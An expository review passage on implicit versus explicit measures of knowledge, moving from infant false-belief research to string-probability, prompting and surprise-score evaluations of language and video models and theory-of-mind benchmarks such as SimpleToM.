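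Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, but this also magnifies the uncertainty. In a study of 40 children with an observed correlation of 0.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.40. If the square root is 0.49, the corrected interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.82, so the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive. This uncertainty matters when interpreting the lack of agreement among implicit false-belief tasks and the unreliable preference scores in the ManyBabies follow-up.

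If a looking test with a reliability of 0.3 had four times as many trials, all equally good, its reliability would rise to about 0.63, and about 40 children would be enough. But infants get bored, so later looks may be worse measurements than the first ones.

### Asking about the right information

Even a real advantage for the indirect measure does not show that people cannot report what they know. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set out two criteria for claiming that someone has learned something unconsciously. The direct test must cover the same information that changed the person's performance (the information criterion), and it must be able to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge (the sensitivity criterion).

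They illustrate both with a 1987 experiment by Pawel Lewicki and his colleagues. A target appeared in one of four quadrants of a screen, and people pressed the matching button. Trials came in sets of seven, and the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on trial 7. Over thousands of trials, people responded faster on the seventh and slowed down when the experimenters changed the rule, but none of them could state it.

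But people could respond faster without learning the whole rule. If the target was in quadrant A on trial 6, for example, it was twice as likely to be in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. Someone who noticed this could have said so, but the experimenters counted only a complete sequence as knowledge. The experiment also fails the sensitivity criterion, because the experimenters asked their questions without the screen, buttons and rapid succession of trials that might have reminded people of what they had learned.

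Perner and Ruffman's objection to the infant false-belief studies is an example of the information criterion. If a toddler looks at the box where a woman last saw her toy because the toddler expects people to look for things where they last saw them, then a question about what the woman thinks tests the wrong information. Asking where she last saw the toy would be a better match.

Shanks and St. John recommend meeting the sensitivity criterion by making the two tests as similar as possible apart from their instructions. Eyal Reingold and Philip Merikle had proposed a similar comparison in 1988. If people told to look for something detect it less well than people whose instructions never mention it, the direct test is probably missing information that people are not conscious of. The argument assumes that the direct test is at least as good as the indirect one at detecting conscious information.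 This is reasonable for adults who only have to press a different button, but less so for a two-year-old, who may find the question harder to follow than the event.

### Why double dissociations do not prove two systems

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. Experimenters often call it a double dissociation when one change affects only the first task and another affects only the second. The thresholds used earlier for graded representations are enough to produce this pattern. If a correct look requires a strength of 0.3 and a correct answer requires 0.6, one change in strength can affect only looking and another can affect only answering.

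| Change | Strength of the representation | Look | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the hiding twice | rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | becomes correct | stays wrong |
| Also shorten the delay | rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | stays correct | becomes correct |

Showing the hiding twice affects only the look, and shortening the delay affects only the answer, yet the child has one representation throughout.

It is no safer to infer separate systems when two patients have opposite impairments, a pattern called a double dissociation. Chater points out that one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, though both foods go through the same digestive system. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) built a single-mechanism neural network that showed apparent double dissociations.

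Dunn and Kirsner recommend looking instead for a reversed association. In this pattern, both scores rise together between one pair of conditions, while between another pair one score rises as the other falls, as in the reversal described earlier.

Kadlec and van Rooij use a simple equation in *Beyond Existence* to show that even a reversed association doesn't establish that the two processes are independent. To make their example concrete, suppose that practice gives a child a skill of *p* but also tires her by *p*², so that her search score is *p* − *p*². The score rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. Her spoken answers depend only on her skill, so they keep improving. The two scores first rise together and then move in opposite directions, even though the same practice completely determines both her skill and her tiredness.

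Convincing reversals are also rare. In 1988, Neil Hayes and Donald Broadbent asked people to make a simulated person friendly by typing in attitudes such as "polite". Participants could explain how the simulated person worked when it reacted to their latest attitude, but not when it reacted to the one before. When the experimenters changed the rule, performance suffered more in the group with the delayed reaction. But when participants also had to generate random letters or digits, it suffered more in the group with the immediate reaction. This looked like good evidence for separate conscious and unconscious learning, but in 1993 Green and Shanks could not reproduce either result. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) conclude that most of the evidence for two systems of category learning, and much of the evidence for two processes in reasoning, disappears under realistic assumptions.

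### Gaps that noise cannot produce

Not every gap is a statistical mistake. Random error moves scores toward chance but not reliably past it. Young children answer false-belief questions wrongly more than 80% of the time, and two-year-olds chose the upper cup less often after watching a ball drop than when they had to guess. Something must be guiding these responses, though it could be a habit or a misunderstood question rather than a false belief about the world.

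A large gap between two measures in the same people is also hard to attribute to noise if both measures use the same scale. In Low and Watts's identity test, 25% of the adults looked first at the correct box, but 95% of the whole group then named it. Both responses are choices between two boxes, so the comparison isn't between a group average and the accuracy of single answers. However, the failed replications of the two-door test show that a difference can be far too large for chance in one experiment and still not appear in the next.

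Comparisons within a single measure avoid the problem of scale. In the towel and button experiments, infants used the same action for visible and hidden toys, and only a visible toy made much difference to how often they used it. Woo and his co-authors found opposite patterns of looking when an actor's view of a picture was blocked and when the picture was only upside down for him. Unreliable measurement does not explain the result of the projectile experiment either, because it could weaken the effect of the platform's height on children's judgements but would not reverse it.

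It is less clear whether the gap in the door task is an artefact, because one group of two-year-olds looked longer at the puppet's empty doorway and a different group chose doors at chance. To show that looking reveals more knowledge about the wall than searching does, researchers would have to give the same children both tests and compare how well a single look and a single search distinguish the correct door from the others.

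## Language and video models: probability and surprise scores compared with answers

Researchers can compare two tests of the same knowledge on many more items with a language model than with a child, who will cooperate for only a few minutes. They can give one model a thousand sentence pairs, test it in two ways on every pair, and score both tests on the same scale, where guessing earns 50%.

The implicit test uses something the model computes anyway. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word or part of a word (a token) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence gives its string probability. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and count the model as correct on a pair if

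log P(good sentence) > log P(bad sentence).

The explicit test is a metalinguistic prompt, which asks the model for a judgement, such as which of two sentences is better English.

### One sentence pair, two verdicts

One test compares the probabilities a model gives to "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". If the log probabilities were −21.3 and −23.1 (invented values), the difference of 1.8 would make the grammatical sentence about six times as probable (e^1.8 ≈ 6), so the model would pass.

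The researcher then puts both sentences in a prompt, numbers them, and asks the model for the number of the better one. Models are sometimes biased toward one number regardless of the question, so she asks twice, swapping the order of the sentences the second time.

| | Grammatical sentence is 1 | Grammatical sentence is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering "1" | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Probability of answering "2" | 0.20 | 0.10 |

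The model's likelier answer is "1" both times, which is right once and wrong once. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, use a score that cancels any fixed preference for one number. It averages the log odds of the correct answer over the two orders:

½ [log(0.70/0.20) + log(0.10/0.80)] = ½ (1.25 − 2.08) ≈ −0.41.

The negative score means the model slightly favors the ungrammatical sentence when asked, although it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Both scores come from the model's probabilities, but the second test is explicit because the researcher asks the model a question, regardless of how the answer is recorded.

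### Older models and harder formats

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared reading a model's probabilities with asking it questions about language. They tested six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave results at least as good as asking. Asking a model to choose the better of two sentences worked better than asking about each sentence alone. The more a prompt's wording differed from plain next-word prediction, the less closely the answers followed the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure on a metalinguistic prompt, one that asks about language, is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge being tested.

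Their method is also becoming harder to use. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI stopped letting users read arbitrary token probabilities from one of its models. Researchers cannot get the access they need to most commercial models, so the implicit test is mostly limited to open models.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology. They predicted that a demanding format would cost a weak model more than a strong one, as it seems to cost younger children more than older ones. Their measure was the demand gap:

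demand gap = log odds of success on the easier test − log odds of success on the harder test.

For example, a model that scores 80% when judged by the probabilities it assigns and 55% when asked for an answer has a gap of 1.19 in log-odds. If the scores are 85% and 80%, the gap is 0.35.

They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, a rough measure of its size). For grammar and word prediction, they compared the models' probabilities with their answers to prompts. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared choosing among fixed answers with producing one. The gap between the two methods tended to be smaller in larger models in all four areas, and the trend was statistically significant in three. The gap also shrank as a single model was trained, and that model showed its abilities earlier on the less demanding tests.

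The grammar result is the least secure of the three (p = 0.046). Two of the five model families hardly rose above chance on the grammar prompt at any size tested, so their gaps stayed flat. Hu and Frank also used a single prompt for each task, and none of their models had been further trained to follow instructions, which probably made the prompts unusually demanding. Still, many of the smaller models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability but did badly when asked, so ignorance of grammar cannot explain their wrong answers.

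The choice of test also led to a dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether sentences were grammatical. People answered more accurately than the models, especially when the sentences were ungrammatical. The models tended to answer "yes" to everything, and often changed their answer when the researchers repeated the question. Jennifer Hu and four colleagues (2024) turned the same materials into sentence pairs, compared the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences in each pair, and concluded that the models agreed well with human judgements. Evelina Leivada and her co-authors replied that Hu's group was holding models to a different standard from people.

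They have a point, because choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one, for people as well as models. But the same question can place different demands on people and models. Adults already know what "grammatical" means and how to answer, whereas the prompt also tests whether a model knows these things.

The tendency to answer "yes" accounts for only some of the errors. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of grammatical sentences and 70% of ungrammatical ones. It is right 60% of the time, and its sensitivity (the d′ used earlier to compare reaction times with answers) is 0.76. Without the bias, the same sensitivity would still give only 65% correct, because the model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence only weakly.

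### Larger models that do better when asked

More recent work has found that the advantage of probabilities can reverse. Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters on about a thousand sentence pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when scored by probability, and larger ones were more accurate when asked.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) reports a reversal in smaller but newer models. Pasternak tested whether models know which word to stress. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", it is natural to answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" and odd to answer "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". Either answer is a good sentence by itself, so a model has to use the question to choose between them. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs and marked the stress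 in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics. He tested 17 models with 0.6 to 35 billion parameters.

All 17 models scored above chance when measured by string probability, and for the smaller models this worked better than any prompt. But three models from Google's Gemma 4 family did much better when asked to choose between the sentences, and the highest score in the experiment, 95.3%, came from a prompt. Larger models also scored slightly above chance when Pasternak removed the question or background, so some pairs could be answered without them, but this effect was too small to explain scores this high. Asking for a yes-or-no judgment on one sentence at a time worked worst, as it did with the older models Hu and Levy tested.

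A recent model can still show a bias when asked direct questions. *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies* tests GPT-5.2 on 235 pairs of true and false claims about syntax. The model reliably rejected the false claims but also rejected 48% of the true ones. This is the opposite of the "yes" bias in the older models, though judging claims about syntax is a different task from judging sentences. The paper attributes the pattern to caution more than to missing knowledge. The model would have scored much higher on a test of only false claims than on a test of only true ones.

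### Whether answers draw on the same probabilities

A model might answer a question about grammar by using the probabilities it would assign to the sentences, much as a speaker relies on her sense of what sounds right. Song and colleagues tested this by comparing models' answers with the probabilities they assigned to pairs of sentences. Most models were accurate by both measures, but the two agreed only weakly on individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was around 0.25.

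Two tests can agree often and still have a low kappa. If each test is right on 90% of pairs and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of pairs. With a kappa of 0.25, they agree on only about 87%. The low kappa means that the tests mostly go wrong on different pairs.

To test for introspection, Song and colleagues used both probabilities and answers to measure how strongly each model preferred one sentence over the other. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should track those probabilities better than they track another model's. But similar models will have similar preferences, so the researchers included models that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started.

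A model's answers correlated with its own probabilities no more strongly than with those of a nearly identical model, and the correlation with its own never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word, which included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge models use to answer questions about language is distinct from the knowledge they use to produce it.

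The comparison with near-twins is a severe test because their probabilities were so alike that a model with access to its own probabilities would gain little from it. But the researchers also found no sign of such access when they compared less similar models and adjusted for how similar they were. As they acknowledge, this is a null result, and larger or commercial models might behave differently.

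The inference that the two tests measure separate kinds of knowledge is less secure. The size of a probability difference depends on how rare the words are as well as on how bad the grammar is, and the answers depend partly on the prompt. Both effects would weaken the correlation even if the tests drew on the same grammatical knowledge. Pasternak suggests another possibility, that string probability tests how a model produces sentences, while a prompt tests how it interprets sentences it receives. Neither would then be the single correct measure of what the model knows about language.

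### What else string probability measures

Like looking time, string probability depends on more than the knowledge a researcher wants to measure. Each extra token multiplies the string's probability by a number below one, so longer strings tend to have lower probabilities. Researchers can adjust for length by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, but this can change which answer scores higher. If a two-token answer has a log probability of −6 and a four-token answer has −8, the first has the higher total, but the second has the higher average per token (−2 against −3).

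A sentence's probability also depends on its content. A model might well give the ungrammatical "The dog bark" a higher probability than "The aardvark yodels", because aardvarks and yodeling are rare subjects. No cutoff could then separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by probability alone. Roni Katzir has argued that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models.

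*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) formally defends the use of sentence pairs. It treats a string's probability as the result of two hidden variables, the message and whether the string is grammatical. The difference in log probability between two sentences therefore has a part due to their messages and a part due to their form. If the messages are nearly the same, as in the sentences about the keys, the difference mostly reflects grammar. If an archer releases an arrow in one sentence and an interview in the other, the difference mostly reflects plausibility, which is what Hu and Levy used that pair to test.

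Even a good pair needs a control, because a model that assigns "are" a higher probability than "is" regardless of the subject would pass on "The keys to the cabinet are". The same model would fail on "The key to the cabinet is", so including both versions controls for this kind of bias, as it did in the two-door test.

Probability can also understate a model's knowledge. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026) describes how a model can split its probability among different ways of writing the same answer. "Paris" and "PARIS", for example, may each score lower than a wrong answer with only one common spelling.

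Pasternak thinks something similar lowered the accuracy of string probability in his experiment. Models rarely put a word in bold or italics unprompted, so a sentence with such formatting is an unlikely output wherever the stress falls. In a prompt, the formatted sentences are part of the input, so their low probability as output matters less. To test this, he replaced the usual formatting with random punctuation, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell on both tests, but further for string probability. Forced-choice prompts now did significantly better than string probability in 12 combinations of model and prompt, up from five.

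This supports his explanation, though seeing both sentences side by side may also help a model work out what the strange punctuation means. Either way, a model can fail the implicit test on a contrast it handles well when asked. Some researchers look for knowledge of grammar in a model's internal activations instead, but the signals they find may reflect only probability too. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes a check for this.

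### Whether a model has competence apart from its behavior

These comparisons assume that a model can know something and fail to show it. In a passage that Hu and Levy quote, Katzir rejects this assumption, writing that when language models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". Hu and Levy take his reason to be that a model's architecture, its weights and the preceding text completely determine its next-word probabilities. More time can help a person who stumbles over a complicated sentence, but it would not change those probabilities.

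Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf replied in 2024 that it is a human-centered bias to attribute people's failures to performance limits but refuse to do the same for models. They argue that models have such limits too. A task may demand something irrelevant to the ability in question, a model may be unable to compute enough before it must answer, or another process inside the network may interfere.

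Determinism is also a weak basis for Katzir's conclusion. A pocket calculator with a broken 7 key gets every sum with a 7 in it wrong, however long the user waits. Its design and condition completely determine the error, but its adding circuit works, and replacing the key fixes the error. Similarly, Hu and Levy point out that including examples in the prompt or letting a model write out some reasoning can correct its errors without changing its weights.

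They suggest that string probability could stand for a model's competence and its answers to prompts for its performance. That fitted the models they tested but not the newer results as well. If Gemma 4 models choose the right stress more often when asked than when scored by string probability, then on their view the models' performance would exceed their competence. It makes more sense to treat string probability as another kind of performance, with its own task demands. Katzir's objection still applies to appeals to hidden competence that yield no predictions, but Hu and Frank's work on model size and Pasternak's use of random punctuation both began with a prediction.

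### Surprise scores for video

Researchers have also adapted the violation-of-expectation test to models that learn from video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA, a model developed at Meta and trained without explicit instruction in physics. Its encoder turns video into a representation, a set of numbers summarizing what the video shows. Its predictor learns to fill in the representation of hidden portions of a video from the visible portions.

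The test then works as follows:

1. The researchers show the model the first frames of a clip.
2. The predictor predicts the representation of the next frames.
3. The encoder computes the representation of the frames that actually follow.
4. The distance between the two is the model's surprise.

The researchers repeat this through the clip and average the results. They do the same for a matched clip that differs only in a physical violation, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The model is correct if its average surprise score is higher for the impossible clip. Unlike an infant's results, the model's scores are not affected by boredom or fussiness.

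V-JEPA was correct on 98% of pairs in IntPhys, a set of such clips, and on 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, two other sets. Untrained copies of the network were close to chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys, and Garrido and colleagues argue that a system can learn to detect such violations without built-in core knowledge. But in separate analyses of each physical principle, V-JEPA did not reliably beat untrained networks in either GRASP or InfLevel on solidity, one of the principles that the rotating screen tests in infants.

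For each model and principle, the researchers also chose the number of earlier frames that gave the best score, which inflates results a little. A model that guesses on 100 pairs and gets five independent attempts will have an average best score of about 56%. The researchers applied the same rule to the untrained networks, so the comparison is fair. The rule could not raise a guessing model's score to 98%, but it matters more for the scores in the sixties.

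The study also included Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept video but answer in text. Garrido and colleagues showed each model both clips and asked which was impossible, and the models did little better than untrained networks. The gap between these results and the surprise scores can't be attributed to the measure alone, because different models took the two tests. The models that answered questions had learned mainly from text and had never practiced predicting video, so they may have known less about physics, or they may have known it and been unable to say. To isolate the effect of the measure, researchers would have to give one model both tests, as they do with language models. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

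### When the average hides the event

Within months, Florian Bordes and colleagues (2025) released a harder test, IntPhys 2, which adds changing light, natural obstructions and moving cameras. People identify the impossible clips 96% of the time. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four video models, which scored between 50% and 54%. One was a V-JEPA model they had trained on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. Another, a later V-JEPA model trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52%.

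These scores could mean that the models know little about physics, or that the surprise score is too crude for busy scenes. Su and colleagues plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of clips. The curves for the possible and impossible clips were almost the same, so the verdict depended on a tiny difference between two averages, which noise can easily reverse.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a violation raises a model's surprise by 0.5 in four of a clip's 100 frames. The clip's average surprise rises by only 0.02. If the averages for the two clips in a pair also differ for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the model will be correct on about 66% of pairs, even though it responds to every violation. Two pairs of clips are too few to show that this happened on IntPhys 2, but they are a reason not to treat a score near 50% as proof of ignorance.

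Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, looked for the response to the violation itself. They marked the frames and the parts of the picture where each impossible clip visibly departs from the possible one, and compared the surprise there (the local score) with the average over the whole picture (the global score). For a V-JEPA model partway through training on video from children's head cameras, the two scores gave these verdicts on 150 pairs:

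| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

The global and local scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of these, the model passed the usual test, which uses the global score, but failed on the local score, which measures surprise at the violation. The model was correct on only 44% of pairs by the global score and 47% by the local one, so it is a poor example of success for the wrong reason. The V-JEPA model from Su and colleagues is a better example. On clips that tested continuity, its accuracy fell from about 80% with the global score to 54% with the local one. For a larger V-JEPA model, accuracy on the same clips rose from about 68% to 73%.

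In one example, three models' surprise scores at the place where the violation occurred were higher for the possible event than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suggest that this was because the possible clip contained a moving object that was missing from the impossible one, though they have not tested this. Their explanation is plausible because the exact position of a moving ball is harder to predict than an empty floor. If it is right, prediction error reflects how hard a scene is to predict as well as whether it breaks a rule, much as infants' looking times reflect visual novelty as well as broken expectations.

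Researchers could check this by including as many clips in which a ball appears from nowhere as clips in which one vanishes. Extra error for moving objects would then help the model on half the pairs and hurt it on the other half. The local score also has a weakness, because surprise outside the marked area may still be a response to the impossible event. V-JEPA's encoder uses information from the whole clip to represent each part, so a violation in one corner can change the error elsewhere.

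## Language models that state a fact and fail to use it

Some tests of language models compare questions that ask for a fact with questions that require the model to use that fact. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) mentions an early case from 2023, in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track what people in a story believed but struggled to use those beliefs to choose actions.

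### A can of moldy chips

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test of this kind from 1,147 two-sentence stories. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. In one story, a can of Pringles has moldy chips inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three questions, each with two options:

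1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold? (Pay.)
3. Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model must infer that Mary cannot see into a closed can. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human reviewers approved in every respect.

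The published version covers 21 models. These are some of the scores, with chance at 50%:

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

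All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores don't describe current models. At the time, no one could have predicted the scores in the last two columns from those in the first.

Gu and colleagues then reminded three of the models of their own answer to the awareness question before asking the other two. GPT-4o's scores rose to 82.8% on what Mary will do and 42.2% on whether it was reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose to 96.9% and 84.1%. Telling the models to think step by step generally helped less. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at some length that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control, although the neighbor didn't know about the snake.

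A score of 15% is far below chance, so GPT-4o consistently chose the wrong option. It probably judged Mary as if she knew the chips were moldy, much as three-year-olds seem to assume that Maxi knows what they know. The question's wording may also have contributed, because a model could take "Was that reasonable?" to mean "Is it a good idea to buy moldy chips?"

The test also has a weakness, because the main character is unaware in every story and the correct answers never change. A model that always preferred the negative option would score 100% on awareness and 0% on reasonableness. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 91.8% on awareness, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. The smaller model's higher score looks more like a bias toward "no" than an understanding of what people know. That bias can't explain the wrong predictions about what Mary will do, because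 neither option there is a yes or a no. Adding stories in which Mary has already looked inside the can would show how much of the awareness score comes from the bias.

### How large the gap is, and what causes it

In October 2026, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the gap a formula:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions.

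Explicit questions ask about someone's state of mind, and applied questions require the model to use it. The study tested three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on SimpleToM and three other benchmarks. OpenToM asks, for instance, how a character feels about someone moving a scarf out of a basket, and then whether he thinks the basket is now less full. DynToM asks what a character believes in one scene, and then how his beliefs change over five scenes. The last benchmark, Hi-ToM, has no separate explicit questions, so the researchers computed no gap for it. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

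| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 83.4 − 62.4 = 21.0 | 99.4 − 27.5 = 71.9 | 100.0 − 36.4 = 63.6 |
| OpenToM | 46.5 − 38.0 = 8.5 | 46.1 − 40.9 = 5.2 | 35.1 − 35.9 = −0.8 |
| DynToM | 30.5 − 37.8 = −7.3 | 29.6 − 15.9 = 13.7 | 16.6 − 11.7 = 4.9 |

Only SimpleToM produces a large gap. The small gaps elsewhere don't show that the models use what they know, because the models often did badly on both kinds of question. GPT-oss-20B scored close to chance, which is about 14%, on both halves of DynToM. The SimpleToM figures also combine two very different scores. GPT-oss-20B predicted behavior correctly 69.6% of the time but correctly judged whether behavior was reasonable only 3.1% of the time. A preference for the negative option would produce scores close to this 3.1% and to the model's 100% on awareness.

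The size of the gap also depends on how researchers obtain the answer. Saxena and colleagues took whichever option the model gave the higher probability, while Gu and colleagues had models generate a reply. Gu's scores imply a larger gap for Qwen-2.5-7B (52 points) than for Llama-3.1-8B (42), whereas Saxena and colleagues found a larger gap for Llama (72) than for Qwen (21).

Saxena and colleagues consider whether the models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action, or have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it under normal testing. To find out, they tried to repair the failures. Llama-3.1-8B's score on predicting behavior rose from 28.9% to 63.2% with a reminder, to 66.0% with a solved example in the prompt, and to 69.7% with a reminder and a brief round of training on a solved example. But the solved example lowered the model's score on reasonableness from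 26.2% to 14.0%. On DynToM, all three models still scored below 43% when the prompt included a correct table of the characters' mental states in every scene.

The study concludes that normal testing understates what these models can achieve, but that the improvements do not prove the models already had the knowledge. It leaves open whether they also lack some of the reasoning. This caution is justified, especially for the solved examples, because the correct prediction in SimpleToM is always what an unaware person would do, and one example may teach the model which sort of option to pick.

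### "Thinks" and "looks for"

Two other studies from 2026 show that changing a single verb in a false-belief story can change a model's answer. Both used the same 192 passages. In a typical one, John puts a book in a box, and someone moves it to a basket, either in front of him or while he is away. The passage ends with "John thinks the book is in the" or with an action, such as "John looks for the book in the". The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to "box" and "basket".

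In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and compared them with 613 people who each completed one passage. Whether John saw the move had a reliable effect on the answers of 14 models. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. John's absence changed people's answers more than it changed any model's.

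Averaged over both kinds of story, people and models also chose the box, where John had left the book, more often after the verb "thinks" than after "looks for". The effect was about as large in people as in a typical model.

Trott and colleagues suggest that "thinks" hints at a mistake, because a speaker who knows that the book is in the basket would normally say that John *knows* it is there. A model could learn this association from ordinary text, so the statistics of language could be enough to explain why the verb affects people. The study doesn't show that people acquire the effect that way, however. At least in these models, those statistics didn't fully explain how much people's answers depended on what John saw. The study left out the leading commercial models, which might have come closer to matching people.

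Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, looked at the two kinds of story separately in 17 models and found opposite effects. "Thinks" helped when John's belief was false and hurt when it was true. The contrast was especially large in two versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data researchers can search:

| Accuracy | 13B, action verb | 13B, "thinks" | 32B, action verb | 32B, "thinks" |
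|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's belief is false | 54% | 94% | 83% | 98% |
| John's belief is true | 90% | 19% | 75% | 35% |

A bias toward the box is enough to produce both effects, because the box is the right answer when John missed the move and the wrong one when he saw it. This also reconciles the two studies. For the 32-billion-parameter model, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.6 with the action verb and 1.7 with "thinks". The verb changed which answer the model favored but hardly affected how well it distinguished cases where John saw the move from cases where he didn't. For the smaller model, d′ fell from about 1.4 with the action verb to 0.7 with "thinks". Testing that model only on false beliefs with "thinks" would have given a score of 94% without revealing its low sensitivity.

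Kouwenhoven and colleagues found none of the passages in OLMo 2's training data, and the pattern appeared before any fine-tuning. To test whether the verb caused it, they extracted the difference in another version of the model's internal activity between passages with "thinks" and passages with an action verb. Adding that difference while the model processed an action-verb passage made it more accurate about false beliefs and less accurate about true ones. They conclude that a learned response to "thinks" can override whatever reasoning about beliefs the models do, not that the models cannot reason about beliefs.

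### Acting on a teammate's belief

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, had models play a text-based game in which they must act on what other players know. The model is on a team with player B. Suppose B puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room, and an opponent then replaces the apple with a ball. The experimenter announces that B will have to name what is in the bag, and that a correct answer will earn the team a point. The model can tell a player what a container holds or ask a player about it, either of which loses the team half a point, or it can pass and lose nothing. Here it should tell B about the ball, which leaves the team half a point better off. If nobody had touched the apple, B would already know the answer, and telling B would waste half a point.

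Ten people did well on all the tasks. Among the 28 models, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out their reasoning. Some newer models took what other players knew into account as well as people did. Extra events in the story made little difference to these models, but extra changes in what a player knew or believed made them less accurate. The best models were nearly perfect when they could write out their reasoning first.

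Ackerman checked whether the failures without written reasoning came from misunderstanding the game. When he asked some of the more capable models what B wrongly believed, they were right 99.7% of the time, but they chose the right action only 64.3% of the time in the task that mixed true and false beliefs. When the prompt listed what each player knew and believed, instead of telling the story, the figure rose to 97.4%, so the models could follow the rules. Ackerman concludes that they do not track beliefs in a form they can use to reason about what to do.

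The gap between 99.7% and 64.3% overstates how much worse the models were at using B's belief than at stating it. The direct question covered only false beliefs, while models without written reasoning tended to go wrong by telling B something B already believed correctly. To avoid that mistake, a model has to compare B's belief with the contents of the bag, which the direct question doesn't require. In the task about whether B knew the contents at all, which allows a closer comparison, the models gave the right answer 95.0% of the time and took the right action 89.3% of the time.

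The models did badly on both measures when they were the ones who lacked information. If a model's own player had left the room and might have missed a change, the model should have asked B before answering. The models chose correctly 53.2% of the time, about chance, and when asked whether they knew, they were right only 61.5% of the time. Because they showed little sign of recognizing when they lacked information, their poor choices don't show a failure to use that knowledge.

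### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap in tests unrelated to other minds. They argue that an exam can test understanding of a concept with only a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, which well-chosen questions can rule out. Someone who can clearly define a haiku, for example, can usually recognize one. But if a model misunderstands haikus in ways that no person would, the exam's linking assumption fails for that model, and its definition is much weaker evidence of understanding.

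Psychologists test whether a child recognizes itself by putting a red dot on the child's forehead and seeing whether the child touches it when looking in a mirror. Hu and colleagues point out that an engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for children.

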